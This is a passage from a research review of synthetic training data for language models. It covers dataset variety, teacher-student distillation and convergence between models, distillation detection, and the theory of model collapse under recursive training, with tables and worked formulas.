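Both studies are also relevant to discarding instructions when all the teacher's responses are wrong, which was described earlier as a cause of narrowing. Kopiczko and colleagues trained OLMo 3 on either 400 mathematics problems with correct final answers or 400 with wrong ones, using each problem 16 times. Training on wrong answers gave better results on GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%) and AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%), and slightly worse results on AIME 2025 (33.3% against 34.2%). The researchers suggest that the teacher tends to fail on harder problems, and that a student can learn from a serious attempt even if the final answer is wrong.

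Guha and colleagues found little benefit from checking answers either. In mathematics, keeping only the answers that a GPT model approved gave an average of 40.0, while keeping a random half gave 41.6. People who build reasoning data for supervised fine-tuning may therefore be removing hard instructions for no gain. This doesn't apply to RLVR, where training with a wrong reference answer would reward wrong solutions.

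### LIMO and comparisons across public datasets

LIMO is a set of 817 carefully chosen mathematics problems with detailed solutions. *OpenDataArena* includes it in a comparison of more than 120 datasets, based on over 600 training runs with fixed settings for each type of model. In a published ranking of 23 of these datasets, LIMO ranked fourth overall when the base model was Qwen2.5, ahead of Tulu 3, which has 939,000 rows. It ranked fourteenth when the base model was the newer Qwen3.

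In mathematics alone, LIMO ranked 17th with Qwen2.5 and 16th with Qwen3, while a set of 558,000 mathematics examples from the AM-Thinking collection ranked first with both. When the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on LIMO, its mathematics score fell. They suggest that a weaker base model needs more examples because it learned less in pretraining. A small set can work well with a strong base model, but models trained on large sets of good solutions still score higher.

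*OpenDataArena* also reports how dataset traits correlate with results on Qwen2.5. Average response length had a rank correlation of 0.81 with mathematics scores but −0.29 with code scores. Traits of the instructions alone correlated less consistently with results. Clearer instructions correlated with lower mathematics scores (−0.51). A model's estimate of how much reasoning an instruction needs correlated positively with code scores (0.54) but negatively with mathematics scores (−0.69). The paper concludes that responses determine most of a dataset's value.

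These correlations can't show whether variety matters, because none of the traits in the paper's list of definitions measures it. They also mix several causes. For example, datasets with long responses tend to be newer and to come from stronger teacher models, so length may be a proxy for the quality of the reasoning.

Six of the 23 ranked datasets also have Vendi scores from Li and colleagues' audit, described in the previous section. The table lists these six datasets with their Vendi scores and their ranks for Qwen3.

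| Dataset | Vendi score | Mathematics rank | General rank | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| herculesv1 | 397 | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Tulu 3 | 376 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| MegaScience | 374 | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| OmniThought-0528 | 163 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 133 | 6 | 16 | 6 |
| MiroMind-M1-SFT | 109 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Among these six datasets, more variety goes with a worse overall rank. The rank correlation between variety and performance is −0.94 with Qwen3 and −0.37 with Qwen2.5. This doesn't show that variety does harm, because the three less varied datasets consist largely of long reasoning by strong teachers, and a large share of the tests are in mathematics. The audit and the ranking may also have used different versions of some datasets, since they list different sizes for two of them. But the table does confirm Jung and colleagues' warning that when quality isn't controlled, a variety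 score is little help in predicting which dataset will produce the better model.

The best general dataset for one model may not suit the next. The rank correlation between datasets' results on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 was 0.90 in mathematics but −0.32 on general tests. With 23 datasets, the negative correlation could easily be due to chance, so it is safest to say that the two general rankings have little in common. *OpenDataArena* suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach.

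### Why the experiments disagree

Separating the number of instructions from their spread resolves some of the disagreement. Kopiczko and colleagues drew their small sets at random from data that covered mathematics, coding, precise instructions and general conversation. A random set of 400 has a 2% chance of missing a topic that makes up 1% of the pool and a 67% chance of missing one that makes up 0.1%, so the random sets lost mostly repetition and rare topics. Jung and colleagues' set from 100 seeds had far more problems but fewer ways of solving them, and it lacked common kinds of reasoning.

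Derived datasets can differ from their parents in either way. Re-answering keeps every kind of task, so the results for multiple answers suggest it should do little harm. Generating thousands of problems from a few seeds, or filtering out one kind of task, is closer to what hurt the models in Jung and colleagues' experiments. However, none of these studies compared models trained on a dataset with models trained on its descendants, so the effect of a real chain of derivations still has to be inferred.

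The effect also depends on what the model already knows. The small models in the string experiment had to learn their task from scratch and needed hundreds of rules. Current base models have seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining and may need only a few hundred examples to use it well. That would explain why LIMO helped Qwen2.5 and not Llama-3.1. Repetition could therefore do more harm in subjects that pretraining covers poorly, where fine-tuning has to teach the skill itself.

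The experiments also held different quantities fixed. Guha and colleagues fixed the number of rows, so every extra answer replaced a new question. Kopiczko and colleagues instead fixed the number of training steps, which meant that adding new examples reduced the practice on old ones. Neither result means that new instructions are worthless when a developer can add them without removing answers or reducing practice. Guha and colleagues' models kept improving as their datasets grew from 316 rows to 31,600.

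Most of the tests are about reasoning, knowledge or code, and there is much less evidence on open-ended requests, such as advice or creative writing. Havrilla and colleagues found that the measures of variety that track performance differ from task to task, so a measure that works for mathematics may predict the quality of conversation poorly. The general tests in OpenDataArena don't settle this, since they cover reading comprehension, exam questions and precise instructions.

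The same problem affects comparisons of broad datasets. Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Tulu 3 and on SmolTalk, which has three times Tulu 3's share of editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice. The average scores over 14 tests were close, at 50.3 for Tulu 3 and 51.4 for SmolTalk. The researchers then built a smaller dataset from good examples in both, keeping a spread of tasks. It matched or beat the originals on key tests with 14% fewer rows than Tulu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. The tests contain almost none of the tasks on which the two original datasets differ most, so removing every request for help with a difficult letter from a dataset could leave the model's score nearly unchanged.

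## Does learning from shared teacher models make models alike?

Datasets with different instructions can share an origin if the same teacher model wrote their responses. In controlled experiments, student models pick up a teacher's phrasing and habits, and two students trained on the same teacher's responses become hard to tell apart. Widely used models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. But nobody has shown how much of that similarity comes from shared teachers and how much from similar pretraining data or from preference training, which trains a model to give the kinds of answer raters prefer.

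### What a student learns from its teacher

Supervised fine-tuning treats every feature of the teacher's response as correct. If the teacher puts key terms in bold or always offers five options, the student learns to do the same, whether or not this improves the answer.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured such habits by training a classifier to identify which of five models (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) wrote a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed the punctuation and shuffled the words, so much of the difference lies in word choice. It was 91.4% after another model paraphrased the texts, which suggests that the models also differ in what they include.

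The researchers then fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by ChatGPT. In a second experiment, they had the chat versions of Llama and Gemma answer the UltraChat prompts, and trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each set of answers.

| Base models | Teachers | Instructions | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different (Llama and Gemma) | Same (ChatGPT) | Same | 59.8% |
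| Same (Qwen) | Different (Llama and Gemma) | Same | 98.9% |

Guessing would give 50% in both rows. Without the shared training, the classifier could tell Llama from Gemma with 96.5% accuracy, so training on one common dataset removed most of the difference between them. The second row shows that common instructions aren't enough to make models this similar, even when the students start from the same base model. The experiment didn't include a pair of models fine-tuned on the same human-written dialogues. Those might have become similar too, so the results don't show that a model's responses have a stronger effect than human ones.

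Student models also copy their teachers' sentence structure. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught You That?* that shared word sequences are an unreliable way to identify a student's teacher. Sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner-adjective-noun, work better because students tend to use the same ones as their teachers.

Models that act as agents also inherit habits of action. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on records of Claude's work on software problems. The student used every type of action the teacher used, but relied more heavily on a few of them. The entropy of its choices was 0.41 bits lower, which is equivalent to choosing among about a quarter fewer equally common actions. This result comes from only one pair of models.

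Models can also inherit a teacher's gaps. If two builders use the same teacher and discard the problems it never solves, they will tend to lose the same kinds of hard problem, even if they start with different problem sets.

### Why different instructions may not keep students apart

Suppose a teacher model begins 30% of its answers with "Certainly", and two developers each collect 10,000 of its responses, with no instructions in common. About 30% of the responses in each dataset will begin with "Certainly", with a typical sampling error of about half a percentage point, so both students will learn nearly the same rate. The same is true of any habit that doesn't depend on the topic. But a student learns how the teacher writes sonnets only if some instructions ask for poetry.

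Random variation in a teacher's answers tends to make its students less alike. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) reports that the variance between separately trained students of one teacher grows linearly with the noise in the teacher's outputs. The result is exact for linear regression, and experiments with neural networks followed the same pattern.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a teacher's habits carry over to new prompts. The researchers fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, each on answers from one of three teachers, then used the student's sentence patterns to try to identify its teacher from four candidates. To count as a success, the method had to identify the teacher on two sets of prompts, including one that the student hadn't trained on. It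 succeeded for 18 of 19 students in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method didn't wrongly attribute any student to one of the others.

Habits that carry over to new prompts would make students trained on different instructions converge. But Jang and colleagues compared students only with possible teachers, not with each other, so this convergence is still an inference.

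The habits can also survive later training. Jang and colleagues examined twelve public models that other groups had built from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any new R1 answers. On four sets of prompts, the sentence patterns pointed to R1 for all twelve models, but for neither of the base models from which the students were made. However, further supervised fine-tuning sometimes made an earlier teacher impossible to identify. Two students may therefore become less alike if their developers train them further on different material.

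### One source, several sources or people

If one teacher passes on its habits, a mixture of teachers might preserve more variety. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (Schaffelder and Gatt, 2025) tested this by comparing three sets of answers to the same questions, about 13,500 from Dolly, a dataset with human-written answers. In the single-source version, one Llama 3.1 model answered every question. In the multi-source version, Llama and three models from other developers each answered a quarter. The third version kept the human answers.

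They repeated this with small, medium and large source models. The large ones were Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. They then fine-tuned the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the results.

The models' answers differed from people's before any training. They averaged 243 tokens, while people's averaged 79. The models also repeated more of their own wording, and their vocabulary grew more slowly as the amount of text increased. The two sets of answers differed only slightly in variety of meaning.

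The table shows the results for the 8B model with small sources and the 70B model with medium sources. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and a score of 1 means the model predicts it perfectly.

| Measure | Model | No fine-tuning | One source | Four sources | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of its answers to the original Llama | 8B | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.38 | 2.68 |
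| | 70B | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| Perplexity of human answers to the fine-tuned model | 8B | 8.33 | 11.04 | 6.88 | 4.34 |
| | 70B | 5.94 | 5.86 | 4.42 | 3.68 |
| Variety of wording within an answer | 8B | 75.1 | 73.1 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| | 70B | 78.1 | 75.8 | 77.4 | 80.6 |
| Variety of wording across answers | 8B | 55.1 | 53.7 | 53.0 | 52.1 |
| | 70B | 58.4 | 55.1 | 58.9 | 61.5 |

Schaffelder and Gatt conclude that training on several sources can reduce the narrowing that a single source causes. The clearest support comes from the second measure, which tests how well a model predicts human writing. The 8B model got worse at this after training on one source and better after training on four. Training on human answers helped most, but the test answers came from the same collection, so this was the easiest condition to do well in.

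The first measure is harder to interpret. The original Llama would assign a low probability to text in any unfamiliar style, even if the fine-tuned model used that style in every answer. A higher score therefore shows that the fine-tuned model's answers differ more from the original's, but not necessarily that they have become more varied.

The effects on variety of wording were small. Within answers, wording was more varied with four sources than with one in all four comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Across answers, the 8B model's wording was slightly less varied with four sources than with one. Variety of meaning didn't change significantly in any condition.

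A larger problem is that the single source was always a Llama model. The 8B model in the table and the 70B model each learned from their own answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of having one source with the effect of a model learning from itself. Training on one outside teacher, such as GPT-4o alone, would have separated the two. The quality of the source may also matter. The 70B model became worse at predicting human text when it learned from the 8B model (6.88), but not when it learned from the 405B model (5.71).

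The study also measured how varied each model's answers were, not how similar different models were to each other. If many developers used the same mixture of four teachers, each student model might give fairly varied answers and still closely resemble the others.

Schaffelder and Gatt next tested safety with 886 harmful requests and 1,120 prompts that combined such requests with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to bypass a model's refusals. A judge model scored each answer from 1 (safe) to 5 (detailed and harmful). On the plain requests, training on human answers raised the average score by 1.93 points for the 8B model and 0.90 for the 70B model, while training on model-written answers raised it by only 0.06 and 0.01. But the models trained on human answers wrote lower-quality responses, so a harmful answer from a model trained on model-written answers might be easier to act on.

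Using more source models didn't consistently make the trained models safer. When the sources were small, models trained on one source gave more harmful answers than models trained on four. But when the sources were medium or large, the 70B model gave more harmful answers to the jailbreak prompts after learning from four sources than from one. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that source models that refuse in different ways may give the student conflicting signals, but they didn't test this. The judge that scored the answers was itself Llama 3.1 70B, and no person checked a sample of its scores.

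Fine-tuning also weakened the models' preference for their own writing when they judged summaries. On a scale where 0 means no preference, the 8B model's bias fell from 0.258 to 0.193 after fine-tuning on one source, 0.159 on four sources and −0.013 on human answers. This could affect later datasets, because builders often use models to decide which responses to keep.

### Measuring distillation by likeness

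In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Outside researchers usually have only a model's answers as evidence of distillation, so they check whether those answers resemble a suspected teacher's.

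In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to rate, from 1 to 5, how similar several models' answers were to those of GPT-4o's August 2024 version. The earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17, DeepSeek-V3 4.10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.74 and Llama 3.1 70B 3.63. The researchers treat high scores as a sign of distillation.

To check the measure, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. On one set of difficult prompts, its score rose from 3.55 after one pass through the data to 4.22 after three. The score therefore responds to copying, but it can also rise when two capable models solve the same mathematics problem, since they will reach the same answer, often by the same steps. The ranking also depends on the measure. When they counted shared word pairs instead, Microsoft's Phi-4 was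 closer to the reference model than OpenAI's earlier version of that model was.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Look the Same*, tried to avoid this problem by ignoring behaviour that a task requires. To cancel a flight, every agent has to call the cancellation tool, but only some check the booking first. The researchers counted a tool as optional if some successful models used it and others didn't. In a controlled distillation experiment, the student became more similar to its teacher and less similar to another model on their measure of tool use, but more similar to both on more general measures.

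They then compared 18 models with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thinking version of Moonshot's Kimi-K2 agreed with Claude's optional choices 82.6% of the time, slightly more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 (81.0%). But the version of Kimi-K2 without thinking scored 70.2%, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.6 scored between 68.5% and 76.9% depending on its reasoning setting. Changing a setting can move the score by 8 points, so a similar gap between two companies' models is weak evidence about their training data.

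Similarity between two models' answers also doesn't show which model learned from the other. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of their classifier's training and recorded which of the other models it assigned that model's answers to. It assigned 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT, which could mean that Grok learned from ChatGPT's text. But it also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4, which came out later and so can't have been the teacher.

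### Do widely used models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of similarity between models, collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. The average similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers suggest shared data pipelines and synthetic data as possible causes but don't test either.

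Whether 0.8 is high depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared it with pairs of answers to different requests, which typically score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that almost any two sensible answers to the same request would beat this baseline, because they share a topic and vocabulary. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and looked for pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To tell the ideas apart, they used a language model that read the answers and, separately, an algorithm that grouped the answers' embeddings.

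| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, according to embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |

Many answers with different ideas therefore pass the 0.8 threshold. But pairs in the original study pass it about two to three times as often, so a real effect remains. (The last row comes from a test with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The figures for ordinary sampling were at least as high.)

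The comparison may also underestimate the effect, because Schaeffer and colleagues took their baseline pairs of different ideas from models, not people. If shared teachers have given these models a common style, even their different ideas would look more alike, and subtracting the baseline would remove some of the similarity that distillation caused.

Only human answers to the same requests could settle this, and neither study includes them. People might well choose a river as a metaphor for time too, since the comparison goes back to ancient Greece. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with online workers but didn't use the results, because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

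The river metaphor was also the main example in *Artificial Hivemind*. In the 2025 version, Jiang and colleagues wrote that answers to a request for a metaphor about time formed "just two primary clusters", rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 90.2% of the original answers available to them and weaving in 3.3%. The rest were spread over many rarer images. In the revised version of October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster "a secondary one". Time was also an unusually favourable example, because answers about it were among the least varied for the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

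Newer models don't seem to be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected fresh answers from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805. When they asked for the startling imagery of a poet who avoids clichés, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers were too unclear to classify. Models may therefore be more alike in their default answers than in what they can write.

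### Pretraining and preference training as other causes

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared versions of OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. For most of the *Artificial Hivemind* requests, a model's answers already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning alone. Preference training and RLVR raised the similarity only slightly, even though preference training rewards answers that most raters like. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, including any teacher's responses, are therefore more likely to be the main causes in these models.

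To separate these two, the researchers fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the format but didn't mention any of the five test topics or the images the model later favoured. The model still developed a favourite image for four of the topics.

Adding one example with a topic's favourite image made that image appear in 48% to 92% of answers. Adding one example with an implausible image, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect, but the model learned the sandwich image after five to seven exposures. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens preferences from pretraining and rarely adds new ones.

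The experiment is good evidence that a model can acquire a favourite answer without a teacher. It is weaker evidence that teachers add nothing, because seven copies made up less than 1% of this small dataset, while a teacher's favourite phrase can appear in thousands of rows of a large distilled dataset. The study also used only one base model, so it is better evidence about why a model repeats itself than about why different models give the same answers.

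Shared pretraining data can also make different models alike. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) describes three models of different sizes trained from scratch on the same text. A classifier identified which model wrote an answer 55.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The three models were harder to tell apart than models from different developers, and size may account for some of the differences that remained between them.

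Pretraining and distillation also overlap, since web text now includes the output of other models. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with prompts designed to break down a model's identity. The base version identified itself as another known model in about 21% of attempts, compared with 0.1% for the instruction-tuned version. The base model probably learned to do this from web pages written by or about other assistants. Developers who never deliberately use a teacher model may therefore still train on text from one.

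### What a causal test would need

A causal test would need student models whose full training history is known. Existing models are a poor starting point, because *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) warns that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other. Researchers could avoid this problem by pretraining two base models on different text collections that both predate ChatGPT's release.

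Researchers could then vary the other causes separately. For each of two base models, they would train students on answers from teacher A, teacher B or people, using two non-overlapping sets of instructions. Half of the students would also get preference training. This makes 24 combinations, or 72 students if they train three per combination to measure random variation, which is manageable for small models.

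The most useful comparison, which Sun and colleagues did not make, is between two students with the same teacher but different instructions. If they are more alike than two students with different teachers and the same instructions, the teacher affects likeness more than the instructions do. Comparing the students trained on human answers would show how much likeness comes from fine-tuning on any common source. Comparing students with and without preference training would show how much that stage adds, and comparing the two base models would show how much comes from pretraining.

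All the students would answer open-ended requests that weren't in their training data. People whose work the researchers could verify would answer the same requests, to provide the missing baseline. The researchers would also need to measure ideas separately from style, for example by fixing the length and format of answers and having people judge whether two answers express the same idea. If they used a model as a judge, they could show it each pair in both orders, as *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) does, to check that the order doesn't affect its judgment.

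Such an experiment would show how much more similar a shared teacher can make models. To estimate how much of the similarity between commercial models comes from shared teachers, researchers would also need to know which teachers each developer used and how much of the training data those teachers generated.

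## When does theory predict model collapse from recursive training?

The experiments on student and teacher models mostly covered a single round of training, but model collapse develops over many. In the simplest mathematical versions, error grows without limit if each model learns only from its predecessor's latest answers. It stays bounded if the earlier data remain in the training set, or if the answers come from a fixed teacher outside the loop. But these results assume that the training inputs already include every kind of input the model will face, so they can't show whether a dataset lacks some kinds of instruction.

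### The origin of the concern

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They asked what would happen to future GPT models once language models had written much of the text on the web, and described two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare events. In late collapse, its outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and are often much less varied.

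They identify three causes of collapse: a finite sample can miss rare events, a model may be too simple to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best version of the model. The first is enough to cause collapse on its own, and works like the repeated random sampling of instructions described earlier. Once a round's sample misses a rare event, a model that exactly copies the frequencies in that sample can never produce the event again.

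Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, divided the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model predict the 64 tokens after each block. They then trained the next model on these predictions and repeated the process. Performance on real text got worse over the rounds, but only slightly when each round kept a random 10% of the original data.

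In every round, models predicted new continuations from the same original blocks, which resembles re-answering a fixed set of instructions. The experiment is therefore evidence that responses can decay under repeated training, but not that the range of instructions shrinks.

### Eight definitions of collapse

*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 28 papers on model collapse and identifies eight definitions, some of which conflict. Three concern average error on real data, four concern the shape of the distribution the model learns, and one concerns the value of additional data. The table's last column applies each definition to a model that can no longer handle or produce rare instructions.

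| What counts as collapse | Does it fit a loss of rare instructions? |
|---|---|
| Average error rises catastrophically | No, rare cases have too little weight |
| Average error rises at all | Yes in principle, but the rise may be too small to measure |
| Average error grows without limit over the rounds | No |
| Variety shrinks towards zero | Only if almost everything else disappears too |
| Extra data improves the model less than expected | Not directly |
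| Whole kinds of data disappear or blur together | Yes, if a whole kind of task is lost |
| Rare data disappear | Yes, this is the closest fit |
| The model produces things that real data would never contain | No |

Suppose one kind of request makes up 0.1% of use, and a model's failure rate on it rises from 10% to 100%. The overall failure rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at the average would probably miss the loss.

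Even the closest definition of model collapse describes a model rather than a dataset. But when a model writes the instructions, its collapse can also narrow the dataset, because a model that has lost rare requests will no longer generate them.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. In an earlier study of an image generator, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the study called this collapse because error had risen, but another group disagreed because it had stopped rising.

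Average error can be very large even when most runs lose nearly all their variety, as Xu, He and Cheng (2025) show in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*. In their example, each round estimates the variance of a normal distribution from *m* samples, then draws the next samples using that estimate. If the true variance is 1, the expected squared error after *t* rounds is (1 + 2/*m*)ᵗ − 1, which grows without limit, yet the estimated variance shrinks towards zero in almost every run. With ten samples per round, the average squared error after 100 rounds is about 83 million, while the estimated variance in a typical run is about 0.00003. The average is so large because a few runs produce enormous estimates.

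### Re-answering the same inputs in a linear model

Linear regression is simple enough that we can calculate the effect of each round exactly. Each input is a list of *d* numbers, and the correct answer is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by a fixed weight. The answers in the data also contain random noise with variance σ². The model estimates the weights from *T* examples.

*Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) describes the inputs as prompts from a stable population of users. The current model answers the prompts, and its answers train the next model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which even the individual inputs stay the same, which closely resembles re-answering a fixed set of instructions with each successive model.

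The first model learns from real answers. It then answers the same *T* inputs, with fresh noise. Under the replace regime, the next model trains only on these new answers. Under the accumulate regime, it trains on the new answers together with all earlier ones, including the real ones. Error here means the expected squared gap between a model's prediction and the correct answer without noise, for new inputs from the same distribution. If the inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, the error of the *n*th model is:

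Replace: *n* × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

Accumulate: (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/*n*²) × σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024) proved the first result in *Model Collapse Demystified*, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the second. The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error under accumulation stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, no matter how many rounds follow.

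The difference arises because accumulation reduces the influence of each new round's noise. Under replacement, each model inherits its predecessor's error in the weights and adds a new, independent error of the same typical size, so the expected squared errors add up. Under accumulation, the answers from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the training data, so their noise moves the weights only 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error.

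The accumulated dataset is also bigger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third regime to separate the effect of size from that of keeping old data. Each model trains on as many rows as under accumulation, but the previous model generates new answers for all of them. Round *i* then adds 1/*i* of the original error, instead of 1/*i*² as under accumulation. The total error grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, but still without limit.

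For example, with 10 weights, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, the first model has an error of 10/100, or 0.1.

| Models trained so far | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

If every true weight is 1, a model that always answers zero has an error of 10. After 100 rounds of replacement, the trained model's average error is at least that large. Under accumulation, the error barely changes after the fifth round, even though real answers make up only 1% of the data by the hundredth.

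The error grows more slowly with more examples. With 1,011 examples instead of 111, each round of replacement adds 0.01, so ten rounds produce as much error as one round did with 111. Li and colleagues found public datasets with up to nine steps of ancestry. Even if a model had learned from its predecessor at every step, which is rarely the case, nine small errors might do little harm.

Error growth also depends on the noise in the new answers. If the fitted model answered every input without noise, the next fit would recover the same weights, and error would stay at 0.1 under either regime. Language models usually sample their answers at random, and training never fits those answers perfectly, so each round adds some error.

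Ott strengthened both results by proving that they hold with probability 1, not just on average. With at least three weights, error grows without limit under replacement but settles at a finite value under accumulation. The proofs also allow new inputs in each round, provided they come from the same distribution.

### Small models trained from scratch

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the regimes in practice by training language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model generated a new dataset as large as the original. Under replacement, the models became steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story, but under accumulation their predictions stayed as good or improved. As in the linear model, a growing dataset made only of newly generated stories slowed the decline but didn't stop it.

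The stories used as real data in this experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the small models avoided collapse without any human-written text in their training data. Keeping these original stories from much stronger models in the dataset helped prevent collapse.

The results for images of faces were less reassuring. Error still rose under accumulation, though far more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. Less common features can therefore disappear even while average error rises slowly, and this is the kind of collapse most relevant to rare instructions.

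### Bounded error can still be worse than real data alone

In the linear example, accumulation ends with an error of about 0.16, higher than the 0.10 for a model trained once on the real answers. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) explains that synthetic samples derived from one batch of real data can't contain more information about the true distribution than that batch does. If each of the 100 batches had contained new real examples instead, the error would have been about 0.0009.

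He et al. studied the case where new real data arrive each round but old real data are no longer available, perhaps for privacy reasons. Synthetic data can then help because they carry some information from earlier batches. When each round has equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. For estimating the mean of a normal distribution, this weighting reduces the long-run error to 62% of the error from using only the latest real batch. Weighting real and synthetic data equally reduces it to 67%.

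Generating more data each round can also limit the damage. Xu and colleagues show that when each model learns only from its predecessor's samples, the number of samples has to grow faster than linearly with the round number, and faster still if the estimates are biased. For the mean of a normal distribution, doubling the sample each round keeps total error below twice that of the first model, but the twentieth doubling requires more than a million times as many samples as the first round. Growing the sample with the square of the round number also works, and requires only 400 times as many at round 20.

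*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, but much of the disagreement comes from how collapse is defined. The paper counts added error from synthetic data as collapse, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues require error to grow without limit over the rounds. A model whose error levels off above what real data would give can therefore have collapsed under the first definition but not the second.

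Even when synthetic data has a permanent effect, the added error may be tiny. Suppose a share *p* of the examples comes from a teacher with slightly wrong weights, and the rest are real. In ordinary linear regression with unlimited data and the same distribution of inputs, the fitted weights end up a fraction *p* of the way from the true weights to the teacher's. The remaining error is *p*² times the teacher's error, so when *p* is 10%, it is 1% of the teacher's error. Larger models can behave less simply, and *Strong Model Collapse* finds that model size can make the problem better or worse.

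*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites earlier work showing that accumulating data prevents collapse only if the statistical model meets certain regularity conditions. Linear regression with varied inputs is unusually well-behaved.

### Which models learn from which

The theory so far assumes that each model learns from its own predecessors. Developers also use outputs from other companies' models, and Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) extend the theory to this case in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* They draw a graph in which each point is a model or a source of real data, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second trains on data from the first. This differs from a lineage graph, where the points are datasets.

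Points with no incoming arrows are either supplies of real data or models that no longer change, and Wu and colleagues treat both as stable sources. All the other models train again in every round. The researchers say a model has collapsed if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit.

Wu and colleagues' condition for collapse depends only on the arrows. A model collapses if no path leads to it from any stable source, or if it learns, directly or through others, from a model with no such path. All other models avoid collapse. Wu and colleagues prove this for linear regression and, when samples are very large, for a broader class that includes logistic regression.

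One of their examples shows how much a single arrow can matter. The diagram reduces it to three models, A, B and C.

```
No collapse:   A ───→ B ───→ C ←─── real data
Collapse:      A ←──→ B ───→ C ←─── real data
```

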